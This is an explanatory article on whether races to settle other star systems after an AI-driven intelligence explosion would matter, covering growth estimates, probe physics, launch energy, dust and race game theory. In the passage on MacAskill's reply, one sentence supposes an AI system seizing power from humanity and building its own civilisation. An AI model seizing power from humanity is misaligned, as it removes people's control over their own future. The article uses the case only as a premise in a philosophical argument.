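# Races to settle other star systems after an intelligence explosion, and whether they matter for the long-term future

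## What a race to other stars would be, and what would make it matter

An interstellar race is a contest between groups that can send machines to other stars and want to take those stars before their rivals do. The scenario usually starts with artificial intelligence (AI). For example, AI systems might come to do most scientific research, and a few decades later two rival powers might each be able to launch a small uncrewed craft that travels to another star, mines rock there and builds more machines, including copies of itself. Each power would know that the other could launch too. A handful of philosophers and space researchers have asked whether winning such a race would still make a difference millions or billions of years later. They disagree, mostly about whether either power would still have a rival by the time it could launch.

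### The growth that would make it possible

An intelligence explosion, the first of two bursts of growth before the launch, is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their case for such an explosion on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimate in early 2025, the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, with about 2.5-fold coming from additional hardware and tenfold from running the systems more efficiently. Once AI systems supply as much research effort as humans do, the total grows at roughly the AI rate.

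Technology would speed up by less than research effort, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and find that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade. Their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold rise. That is still a thousand times what is needed when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. This allowance is the weak point of the estimate, since they assume it rather than derive it, and nobody has yet seen how far thinking can replace experiments at such ratios.

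An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Today the supply of workers limits what a country gains from building more factories. If AI takes over supervision and robots take over manual work, that limit disappears. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides the process into three phases: AI systems directing human workers, then machinery that copies itself, then manufacturing with atomic precision. Based on how fast factories now produce robots and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even months.

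Growth could go on for a long time before energy ran out. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the Sun puts out more than a billion times what Earth receives, so the Sun's whole output is at least ten trillion times present energy use. To collect it, an industrial power would build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Reaching the Sun's whole output would take about 43 doublings of energy use, which is 43 years at one doubling a year and less than four years at one a month. No real economy would hold a steady rate through so many doublings, but this arithmetic is why people who take an industrial explosion seriously speak of decades rather than millennia.

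Launching the craft seems to require only a small share of that energy. A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed craft that can build copies of itself and further industry from materials at its destination. MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon that two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold the wiring diagrams of a million human brains, and they see no obvious reason why a "seed" for a civilisation would have to weigh more than about ten grams. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can start a forest. The comparison is generous, because a probe would have to start with bare rock and starlight rather than soil, air and water. But even much heavier probes would need little of the Sun's energy. By their figures, bringing ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take a minimum of less than a minute of the Sun's output. If each probe had to weigh a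 tonne, the minimum would still be less than a day's output, not counting losses at launch and any energy needed for braking.

How soon this could happen depends on whether AI research becomes self-sustaining. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely that AI would match human research effort within two decades, and possible within one. A self-sustaining loop would also require each doubling of research effort to yield at least a doubling of software performance, many times in a row. If the second generation of AI researchers improves its successors by less than the first did, the acceleration soon fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that such a loop would bring accelerating progress at roughly even. One trend they relied on has since sped up. They gave about seven months as the doubling time for the length of machine-learning tasks that leading systems can complete.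 *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for METR's own set of tasks. This is evidence that the systems can do longer stretches of work, but not that the loop already sustains itself, because developers were also enlarging their training runs, by around 4.5-fold a year on the 2025 figures, and a self-sustaining loop would have to continue without additional hardware.

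### How many stars are at stake

The Milky Way holds between 100 and 200 billion stars. Beyond it, the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies now visible. The reachable universe is the region that a probe leaving now could ever reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives its outer bound, for something moving at the speed of light, as a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years in today's distances. That sphere contains fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about ten billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each, or 10²¹ stars in total. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) gives about 2 × 10²¹, a difference too small to affect any argument about interstellar races.

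Ord assumes the standard cosmological model and warns that the limits would need recalculating if the expansion of the universe turned out not to accelerate. His geometry also implies that a probe more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe can never return or send a signal home. Seven-eighths of the reachable universe lies beyond that halfway distance, because volume grows with the cube of distance. People sending probes there from Earth would have to decide what the probes should do without ever learning the results.

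The reachable region shrinks by about one light year in radius each year, and about three galaxies a year drop out of it. Ord (2020) points out in *The precipice* that the relative loss is only about one part in five billion a year. Waiting a century would therefore put roughly one fifty-millionth of the stars beyond humanity's reach. So if haste makes a large difference, it must be by changing who gets the stars.

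### Why it might matter

A race to other stars could matter because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, as MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, and nobody owns them. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, how people first divide the stars could shape everything that follows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give physical reasons why the first mover would have an advantage. Nothing travels faster than light, so once a wave of fast probes has left, a rival may be unable to stop it. Industry already in space also has an advantage over anyone who still has to climb out of Earth's gravity. They add that star systems appear to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it.

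MacAskill develops the point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that happen to be strongest when settlement begins would hold nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a principled scheme of allocation could still rest on bad principles. Owners might later trade stars or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. This is a form of lock-in, a state in which control or values, once set, are very hard to change. MacAskill adopts a somewhat looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about its long-run form drops from high to much lower. By that definition, the division of the stars would count as lock-in if it ruled out most of the futures that were possible before,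 even if the owners went on changing their laws and customs for ever.

Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that a struggle for control of the Earth, or failing that for the Sun's energy, will decide the long-term future before any race to other stars can. He gives those two contests about 70% and 30% of the weight and calls the weight of interstellar competition a "rounding error".

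### Four questions

Although they reach different conclusions, Stone and MacAskill both think that settled star systems favour the defender and that power may concentrate early. Their disagreement breaks down into four questions, and a race to other stars matters a great deal only if the answer to all four is yes.

By the time ships can leave, one actor might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule all others. The launches would then follow that actor's plan, and there would be no race. MacAskill argues that a race to the stars would be important, but in *Persistent Path-Dependence* he also expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country, or one group of allies, far more powerful than everyone else. He can hold both views, since a dominant country may contain rival companies or factions, and an alliance may split. But the more firmly one believes his forecast,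 the less likely one should think a race between equals is.

If rivals remain, how much an earlier or faster launch changes who gets what depends on what the first settler can do before the next one arrives. For near targets, the first settler may have very little time. When two probes follow the same route through the Milky Way at the same speed, one that leaves a year earlier arrives a year earlier, whether the target is four light years away or forty thousand. Even within the galaxy, a difference in speed adds up along the way, so a faster probe can overtake one that left before it. On journeys of billions of light years, the expansion of space widens the gap between arrivals, and at the edge of the reachable universe, where galaxies keep slipping out of range, the later probe may never arrive.

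MacAskill argues that first possession lasts only if defence stays easier than attack up to and including technological maturity, the state in which further research no longer brings much improvement. He concedes that defenders' advantages, such as castles and trenches, have so far been temporary. Stone asks how long before the second arrival a settler must reach a star in order to hold it indefinitely. If the answer is twenty years, a one-year lead would not be enough by itself to hold the star.

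A race could change who owns the stars without making the future better or worse, if the competing groups would do much the same with them. Even if the groups would act differently, it may be impossible to tell in advance which would do better. MacAskill's reply to this second doubt is that most people who worry about the long term have already made such a judgement. An AI system that seized power from humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so calling that outcome worse for the distant future means ranking one set of owners above another. He sees no good reason to allow that ranking while refusing to ask whether a world under American or Chinese dominance would go better. His reply shows that the question is fair but doesn't answer it, and two human powers may well differ from each other much less than either differs from an AI system with alien goals.

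Racing could also do damage no matter who won. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a free-for-all in which competitors burn up the resources of whole stars to push more probes closer to the speed of light, and groups that care only about acquiring more outcompete the others. How much they would waste is unclear, according to the essay, because nobody knows how quickly a settler could harvest most of a star's energy.

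The answers to the four questions are linked, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake. At even odds on each, that would give one in sixteen. If defence is easy everywhere, several powers are more likely to survive until launch and to keep the stars they reach. Easy attack makes it more likely that one power wins at home and that possession of other stars is insecure.

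### Physics, models and judgement

Some numbers in this debate are much better supported than others. The speed-of-light limit and the minimum energy of a moving probe follow from physics. The size of the reachable universe does too, if the standard cosmological model holds.

Estimates of the growth in AI research effort, of a century of progress in a decade, and of how long a Dyson swarm would take to build all come from models whose inputs are partly measured and partly guessed. Supporters of the claim that star systems are defence-dominant argue from distances, energies and signal delays, but the claim also depends on what weapons and shields people could build with technology that doesn't exist.

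MacAskill presents his view that about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future will disappear this century as his own judgement. Stone's split of 70% and 30% is also a personal judgement. When a reader asked about the source of his range of 20 to 60 years for a full Dyson swarm, Stone said that it drew on his unpublished reworking of an earlier model and that people should treat it as subjective opinion.

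## Launching probes to other galaxies from one solar system

Stone reworked an earlier model from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes from the solar system to every galaxy within reach. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when they have had so long to emerge. If humans could easily settle other galaxies, aliens could too, and millions of galaxies are close enough for their inhabitants to have reached the Milky Way by now.

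Armstrong and Sandberg's argument only required the project to be physically possible, so they allowed any technology that follows from two assumptions: people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and machines will eventually be able to do any task that can be done. They expected AI and self-replicating machines to arrive "over the next few millennia".

### A swarm made from Mercury

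The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers that throw rock into space. Factories there turn the rock into solar collectors, made of mirrors and generators, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of this power goes to lifting material off the planet, and that half of the material is usable. They allow five years to turn mined rock into a working collector. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

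The building time matters much more than the supply of energy. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun carries about nine kilowatts per square metre, so a square kilometre of collectors would have about 300 megawatts available for lifting material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules. In a year, that is enough to lift the material for about 130 square kilometres of new collectors, even at the generous four kilograms per square metre that half of Mercury would provide. A collector would therefore lift enough material to replace itself within three days of starting work, but the replacement would take five years to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious guess. They argue that the details hardly matter, because exponential growth completes the swarm in a small number of cycles. That is true for the question of whether aliens could have done it,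 but a difference of a year would matter to two rivals building swarms at the same time.

The schedule leaves out the refineries, launchers and factories themselves. It includes energy for refining, since nine-tenths of the power is either used to process rock or lost, but it depends on the equipment for handling the rock growing as fast as the power to run it.

Heat looks like a harder problem, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention it only briefly, as a worry about cooling the planet's core. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Under the plan, ten times that much energy reaches the planet, nearly all of it in the last four years. If about 3% of it became heat on the ground, every square metre of Mercury would have to shed as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface. No machine could work there, so the final phase would have to be much slower or most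 of the processing would have to happen elsewhere.

### Probes that can stop

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They argue from the example of acorns, as MacAskill and Moorhouse later did. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

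The launcher can stay at home, but the probe has to carry its own brakes. For a rocket, the mass at the start of braking divided by the mass left at the end is exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ w], where v is the probe's speed, c the speed of light and w the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg put w at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for a rocket that burns antimatter. Because w sits inside an exponential, a weak rocket soon becomes hopeless. Fission can stop 30 grams from 50% of the speed of light if the probe sets out at 31 tonnes. From 80% it would have to set out at 32 million tonnes, and from 99% it would have to outweigh Jupiter. They therefore pair each rocket with a speed it can manage:

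| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

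The spare probes allow for collisions with dust. Faster probes can reach many more galaxies because the expansion of space keeps slowing a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at 50% of the speed of light can reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light years away, and one launched at 99% can reach galaxies that are now about 13 billion light years away.

The energy figures follow from the gamma factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A probe of mass m needs at least (γ − 1)mc² of energy to reach speed v. Gamma is 1.15 at half the speed of light, 1.67 at 80% and 7.1 at 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg double the result for losses in the launcher and triple it for losses in the swarm. They also assume that antimatter production is 50% efficient, which is very generous.

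They say the two weakest parts of the design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust. They assume that a fission rocket gets 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50%, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, the same formula gives a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31. The rocket must also consume its own structure as it burns, until only the 30-gram replicator is left. But a chain reaction in uranium needs the better part of a kilogram of fissile material even in the most favourable conditions, so the engine would shut down before the probe had stopped. If a kilogram were left at the end instead, launch mass and energy would rise about 33-fold, but the fission launch would still take only 16 hours of solar output, up from half an hour.

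There may be better ways to slow a probe down. A magnetic sail could push against the magnetic field of the target galaxy, and a probe sent to the edge of its range would arrive with little speed left. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out of their main designs to be cautious. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would need a starting mass of about 20 times its payload to stop from a gamma factor of 10, or 99.5% of the speed of light.

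Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probes with coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets that pull a projectile along, or with lasers or particle beams. They don't work out a design. Accelerating a fusion probe to 80% of the speed of light at 40,000 times Earth's gravity would take a coilgun about 150 million kilometres long, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser or particle beam wouldn't need a structure that long, but it would have to stay focused on the probe over a similar distance.

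On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds solar collectors and then more machinery, and eventually takes a planet apart to build a swarm of its own. It then sends probes to nearly every star in the galaxy at once. Earlier writers had mostly imagined settlers spreading from each star to the next. In this plan, two or three generations of replicators are enough to cover almost every reachable star, and travel takes nearly all the time.

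### What the six hours mean

The six hours in the title are the time a complete swarm would need to collect the energy for the fusion launch. Sending all 1.5 billion probes in that time would mean about 70,000 launches a second, but the launches could be spread out. They also don't require a complete swarm. With a thousandth of the collectors, an actor could power the same launch in 250 days and would have to dismantle only a thousandth as much of Mercury, which would also reduce the heat problem.

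Several actors would therefore likely have the resources to enter a race. Launching a pair of fusion probes to one galaxy would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in six years, which is trivial for anyone with even a small part of a Dyson swarm. As the energy available to a civilisation grows, Armstrong and Sandberg expect space enthusiasts, some religious groups and others with strong views about the future to come closer to launching probes on their own.

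The conclusion holds even if replicators must be far heavier than the paper assumes. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion launch to all 762 million galaxies would take the whole swarm's output for 11,400 years, more than any faction could hope to control. But launching to a single galaxy would take only about eight minutes of that output, so an actor with 1% of the collectors could launch its pair of probes in 13 hours. Control over the sunlight, the launchers or the replicator designs could still limit the number of competitors, and one actor might hold all three even if a launch takes little energy.

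Armstrong and Sandberg write that they don't expect settlement to happen exactly as their paper describes, and Sandberg later called the model an existence proof, which they had not optimised for speed. An error of ten thousand years could change who gets a galaxy in a race, though it would make no difference to the Fermi paradox. They concede, for example, that dust within the Milky Way may rule out launching at full speed from the Sun, so probes might first have to go to staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. A thousand parsecs is about 3,300 light years, so the detour would take many thousands of years, and rivals could fight over the staging points.

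### Copying in flight

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do nothing for most of the journey. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post responding to their paper, calls this wasteful and proposes probes that gather matter on the way and copy themselves without stopping. A single probe would grow into a swarm wide enough to settle a whole galaxy as it arrived. An inert probe would have to land, build an industry and send out a second wave, which would need up to 100,000 years to cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. A self-copying probe could therefore leave ten thousand years later and still get most of the stars. The post says the earlier probe could claim stars within twenty thousand light years of its landing site, but a ten-thousand-year lead at the same speed allows only half that distance.

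One commenter objected that a probe must either bring everything it gathers up to its own speed or stop to collect it. The arithmetic supports this objection. At 99% of the speed of light, a kilogram's kinetic energy is six times what it would release if converted entirely into energy. The probe could keep some of what it gathered without slowing down only by throwing most of it backwards. Conservation of energy and momentum limits the share it could keep to √[(1 − v/c)/(1 + v/c)], or 7%, even with a perfect engine that turned matter into a backward beam of light. With fusion, the limit is about 0.06%.

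A probe would also find very little gas to gather. Interstellar gas has a density of about 10⁻²¹ kilograms per cubic metre, on Sandberg's figures. A scoop of one square metre would meet ten milligrams of it per light year, so a five-kilogram probe would have to travel 500,000 light years through interstellar gas to meet its own mass. The space between galaxies is far emptier. A wider scoop would catch more, but at 99% of the speed of light the oncoming protons would deliver more than a megawatt to each square metre.

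The blogger replied that a probe could make occasional stops and still average more than 90% of the speed of light. This design is more plausible, although the copying would then happen at the stops. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong for probes that stop every billion years and accelerate again. At 50% of the speed of light, the stops extend the probes' range by 86%, which lets them reach more than six times as many galaxies. At 80% of the speed of light, the stops extend the range by 60%.

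The post also imagines societies aboard the probes that invent better engines as they travel. Another objection in the comments was that going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes far more energy for very little gain. Reaching the higher speed takes about three and a half times as much energy, but the gain depends on the distance. The faster probe arrives 900 years sooner on a trip of 100,000 light years and nine million years sooner on a trip of a billion light years.

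However, a launcher could settle a galaxy quickly without copying in flight. It could send a thousand pairs of probes to each galaxy and spread them over its disc, so that nearly every star would lie within about 2,000 light years of a landing site. This would remove most of the delay that worried the blogger, and for fusion probes it would take 250 days of the Sun's output.

### Engineering in 2025 and 2026

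Breakthrough Starshot, the best-known recent attempt to design an interstellar probe, is much less ambitious. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million. A 100-gigawatt array of lasers on Earth would push a sail weighing about a gram for ten minutes, accelerating it to 20% of the speed of light. About 20 years later, the sail would fly past the nearest stars without braking. The beam would deliver 6 × 10¹³ joules, while one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes needs 15 million times as much.

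Starshot's director told Scientific American that the project is on hold (*How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*). Philip Lubin, the physicist whose proposal inspired it, calculated that it had spent only about $4.5 million. James Benford, who led its sail team for several years, disputes that it fell apart. He writes in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026) that the project paused in 2024 to look for wider support and was never cancelled, and that its first phase cost about $25 million. Both sums are estimates by people who worked on the project, and the final report remains unpublished. Even Benford places the results at only level 2 of the 9-level scale that engineers use for technological readiness, which means a concept exists but still needs experiments to confirm it.

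The laser array is furthest from reality. It would combine 100 million small lasers into one beam, while researchers have so far combined only tens in a laboratory. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), Benford puts the design about five orders of magnitude beyond present capabilities in size and power, and thinks laser prices would have to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to keep the cost near $10 billion. Kelvin Long, another early participant, told Scientific American that the price would have to fall from $100 a watt to between one and five cents, a factor of 2,000 to 10,000.

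Work on sails has continued in other laboratories. In 2025, a team at Caltech measured how hard laser light pushed on a membrane 40 micrometres wide that was still attached to springs (The Brighter Side News, *Interstellar travel faces steep hurdles*). A group from Brown University and Delft University of Technology made a reflector 60 millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick. Starshot's sail would need to be four or five metres wide. In April 2026, researchers at Texas A&M University used a laser to move and steer devices smaller than the width of a hair (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Say They’ve Figured Out a Way to Get to Alpha Centauri*). Cornell students have since published results from two lightsail experiments, which included free-flying sails in orbit (Williams 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*).

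Lasers would also push less effectively at the speeds in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because the light reaching a sail loses energy as the sail moves away faster. The Brighter Side News' *Interstellar lightsails resist acceleration above 75% of light speed* covers a preprint by Chao Shen and Jiaze Li in which light scattered by an imperfect mirror can even begin to exert drag on the sail, though the beam's net push is still forward and a perfect mirror avoids the scattering. Even so, a laser launcher for probes at 80% or 99% of the speed of light would need more energy than a fixed 50% efficiency suggests.

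With existing propulsion, the journey to Alpha Centauri would take tens of thousands of years. A non-profit group announced in September 2026 that it would launch a small craft, Fermi Explorer, towards the system by the end of 2029. The Brighter Side News' *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri in 2029* gives its cruising speed as about 23.6 kilometres a second. The slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would travel more than 6,000 times faster. Mining Mercury is also a distant prospect. The European and Japanese mission BepiColombo took eight years to reach the planet and is only the second to orbit it, according to Qatar Day's *ESA Confirms BepiColombo Mission's Successful Entry into Mercury Orbit* (2026).

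None of this rules out the plan in a world where AI produces a century of progress in a decade. Lubin expects a Starshot-like mission to take many people 30 to 50 years of hard work. At ten times the normal pace, that would be three to five years, if building and testing also went ten times faster. But his estimate is for a tiny craft that flies past its target. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, or a rocket that could stop a probe travelling at even a fifth of the speed of light.

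## Two groups that launch together with unequal resources

Suppose two groups can launch probes on the same day with the same technology, but one has more matter and energy. In *Space races*, Sandberg concludes that the richer group gets all the stars if each group can see the other's plans.

### What extra resources buy

Sandberg measures wealth as mass. A group starts with a stock of matter R, makes probes out of a fraction f of it, and turns the rest into energy for the launch. He assumes perfect conversion of mass into energy, so the group has (1 − f)Rc² to spend. The probes have a total mass of fR, and bringing them to a given gamma factor takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two amounts equal gives a simple result:

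γ = 1/f, and therefore v = c√(1 − f²)

For example, suppose group A has 10 units of mass, group B has 5, and each builds probes with a total mass of 2 units. A's probes use a fifth of its mass, so they reach γ = 5, or 98.0% of the speed of light. B's probes use two-fifths of its mass, so they reach γ = 2.5, or 91.7%. Over 1,000 light years, A's probes arrive after about 1,021 years and B's after about 1,091. Over 10 light years, the gap is about eight months.

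Each further doubling of wealth shortens the trip by less. A fast probe falls behind a beam of light by roughly f²/2 of the distance, which is only 2% for A. If A had 20 units instead of 10, its probes would reach a star 1,000 light years away only 16 years sooner.

Perfect conversion is a very strong assumption, since nobody knows a practical way to turn ordinary matter entirely into energy. It also makes the race closer. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the mass as energy. With that yield, A's probes would reach 23% of the speed of light and B's 14%, so the journey of 1,000 light years would take them about 4,300 and 7,000 years respectively. The gap is wider because a large difference in energy changes speed much more at these speeds than it does near the speed of light.

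### Why the richer group wins, and when it doesn't

If A knows where B is sending its probes, A can send probes of the same mass to the same places and use its extra resources to make them faster. Even with 5.01 units of resources to B's 5, A would reach every star first, by five months at 1,000 light years and by a day and a half at 10.

A lead of a day and a half is enough only because Sandberg assumes that a group claims a star by arriving, and that nobody can then take it. He and Armstrong had earlier estimated that settlers would need about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. If a claim were secure only after those 40 years, A would have to arrive about 40 years before B, and the resources it needed to do so would depend on the star's distance. At 1,000 light years, A would need about 6.5 units to B's 5. With 10 units, as in the first example, A would arrive early enough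 only at stars more than about 570 light years away.

B can also send fewer but faster probes. Suppose it uses all its resources on a quarter of the destinations. Its probes then total half a unit, reach γ = 10 and cover 1,000 light years in 1,005 years, 16 years ahead of A's. If A knows which quarter B has chosen, it can copy B's plan with 5 units, add a little to be faster, and use the rest on the other destinations, where it has no rival. A has enough resources to copy any plan B can carry out and still have some left over, so the richer group benefits when plans are known. But if A doesn't know which stars B has chosen, it would need more than 20 units to be sure of winning everywhere.

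This closely resembles the Colonel Blotto game from game theory. Two commanders divide their troops among many battlefields without seeing each other's orders, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. If both randomise optimally, the weaker side wins, on average, a share of the battlefields equal to half the ratio of its army's size to the stronger side's. B has half of A's resources, so it could expect roughly a quarter of the stars instead of none.

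B would have to keep its plan secret only until the launch. A probe travelling 1,000 light years at γ = 10 arrives five years later than light would. A would therefore have at most five years to notice the launch, work out the target and send something faster.

B would also benefit from a speed ceiling, a speed above which dust, radiation or heating would destroy a probe. With a ceiling at γ = 3, A's lead at 1,000 light years would fall from 70 years to 30. With a ceiling at γ = 2, both groups' probes would travel at the same speed, so A's extra resources would give it no lead.

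The table shows the results of Sandberg's formulas at five speeds. The braking column gives the launch mass needed for each kilogram that stops at the target, assuming an ideal rocket that turns all its fuel into light.

| γ | Speed | Years to cover 1,000 light years | Launch mass per kg of payload | Heating by interstellar gas, kW per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 64% of c | 1,565 | 2.1 kg | 7 |
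| 2 | 87% of c | 1,155 | 3.7 kg | 47 |
| 2.5 | 91.7% of c | 1,091 | 4.8 kg | 93 |
| 5 | 98.0% of c | 1,021 | 9.9 kg | 530 |
| 10 | 99.5% of c | 1,005 | 19.9 kg | 2,400 |

### The cost of stopping

The original example ignores braking. If A and B both launch 2 units of probes, A lands 0.20 units of payload and B lands 0.42, because A's faster probes need more fuel to stop. If B landed only as much payload as A, it could launch at γ = 3.55, or 96% of the speed of light, and arrive 21 years after A instead of 70. A faster probe needs more launch energy per kilogram and also weighs more at launch because of the extra braking fuel, so doubling a group's resources raises γ by only about 40%.

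Real rockets would do worse. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) puts the practical limit for a rocket below 70% of the speed of light, or γ = 1.4, because an engine can deliver only limited power for a given load of fuel. That estimate is for a crewed ship that uses its engine both to accelerate and to brake, so a probe that only has to brake might go faster.

Braking against the thin gas between the stars would save the fuel. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, Bailer-Jones (2026) describes two ways to do this: a magnetic sail, with a current in a superconducting loop, and an electric sail, with a grid of positively charged wires. Both would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even with materials that don't exist yet, so they could help a heavy probe but not a 30-gram one.

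### Dust

Sandberg's dust limit is the speed at which the energy of an impact equals the energy that holds the whole probe together:

γ = 1 + km ÷ (m_dust c²)

Here m is the mass of the probe, m_dust is the mass of the grain, and k is the binding energy per kilogram, about 66 megajoules for diamond. For a 30-gram probe and a grain of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, which Sandberg takes as typical, the limit is γ = 22,000, so such grains hardly matter. For a grain of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ kilograms, about a tenth of a millimetre across, the limit drops to 13% of the speed of light. By the same formula, a 3.4-kilogram probe could survive the larger grain at γ = 2, and a 14-kilogram probe at γ = 5.

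The formula underestimates these masses, because a machine usually stops working long before all its bonds have broken. If a tenth of the binding energy were enough to disable a probe, the masses would have to be ten times greater.

The limit for small probes therefore depends on how often they meet large grains, and estimates of this differ by nearly 43 orders of magnitude. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) studied a one-gram craft flying to Alpha Centauri at 20% of the speed of light. A single grain larger than 15 micrometres would destroy it. Using the standard model of grain sizes, they put the chance of meeting one on the way at about 10⁻⁵⁰. Using measurements from the solar system, they put the chance of meeting a grain larger than 10 micrometres at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

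Even the higher figure may be much too low, because the flux formula that Hoang and colleagues use has no term for the probe's speed. Interstellar grains drift through the solar system at about 26 kilometres a second, so a probe at 20% of the speed of light would sweep them up more than 2,000 times as fast as a detector here.

Longer journeys also expose a probe to rarer, larger grains. Extrapolating from the sizes of asteroids, Sandberg estimates that the largest grain a probe would hit while crossing the plane of the Milky Way would be between 7,000 and 20 million times as wide as the median grain it would meet over the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If that median grain is a tenth of a micrometre wide, the largest would be between less than a millimetre and two metres wide. Sandberg calls the model "somewhat doubtful", and the range is too wide to use for setting a speed limit.

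Small grains wear the probe down gradually. At 20% of the speed of light, Hoang and colleagues expect them to remove about half a millimetre of the front surface by the time the probe reaches Alpha Centauri, or up to about three times as much if there is more material along the route. At the same rate, a journey of 1,000 light years would remove between 11 and 34 centimetres. A grain hitting at γ = 5 delivers nearly 200 times as much energy as one hitting at 20% of the speed of light. But its atoms would penetrate much deeper, so the damage might not increase in proportion to the energy, and Hoang and colleagues' calculations only cover speeds up to half the speed of light.

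More recent shielding estimates are also for short, fairly slow trips. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) finds that 1.4 to 3 millimetres of material would probably protect a gram-scale craft from dust, but that the craft would need more against charged particles. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz stops all but the largest grains. He notes that nobody has done impact experiments even at 5% to 10% of the speed of light.

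A group could learn more about the dust along its route by sending cheap probes ahead. According to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), a probe flying edge-on at 20% of the speed of light would hit a dust grain about every three seconds. Acoustic sensors in its rim could count the grains and estimate their masses. A group that did this before its rival would have a better idea of how fast its ships could safely travel.

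### Gas and radiation

Interstellar gas hits a fast probe as a steady beam of protons. Sandberg gives the heating as γ(γ − 1)ρc²v per unit of frontal area, where ρ is the density of the gas. A long, thin probe stays cooler because it meets little gas and can radiate heat from its sides. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about γ = 12, and a one-metre rod with a front of one square centimetre would reach it at about γ = 96.

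Gangwar (2026) agrees in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* that gas heats a fast probe much more than it slows it, but his figures don't support his claim that no passive material could survive the heat. He calculates a heat load of about 116 kilowatts per square metre. A dark surface that radiated this away from its front alone would settle at about 1,200 kelvin, and graphite, one of the shield materials Hoang and colleagues consider, can withstand much higher temperatures.

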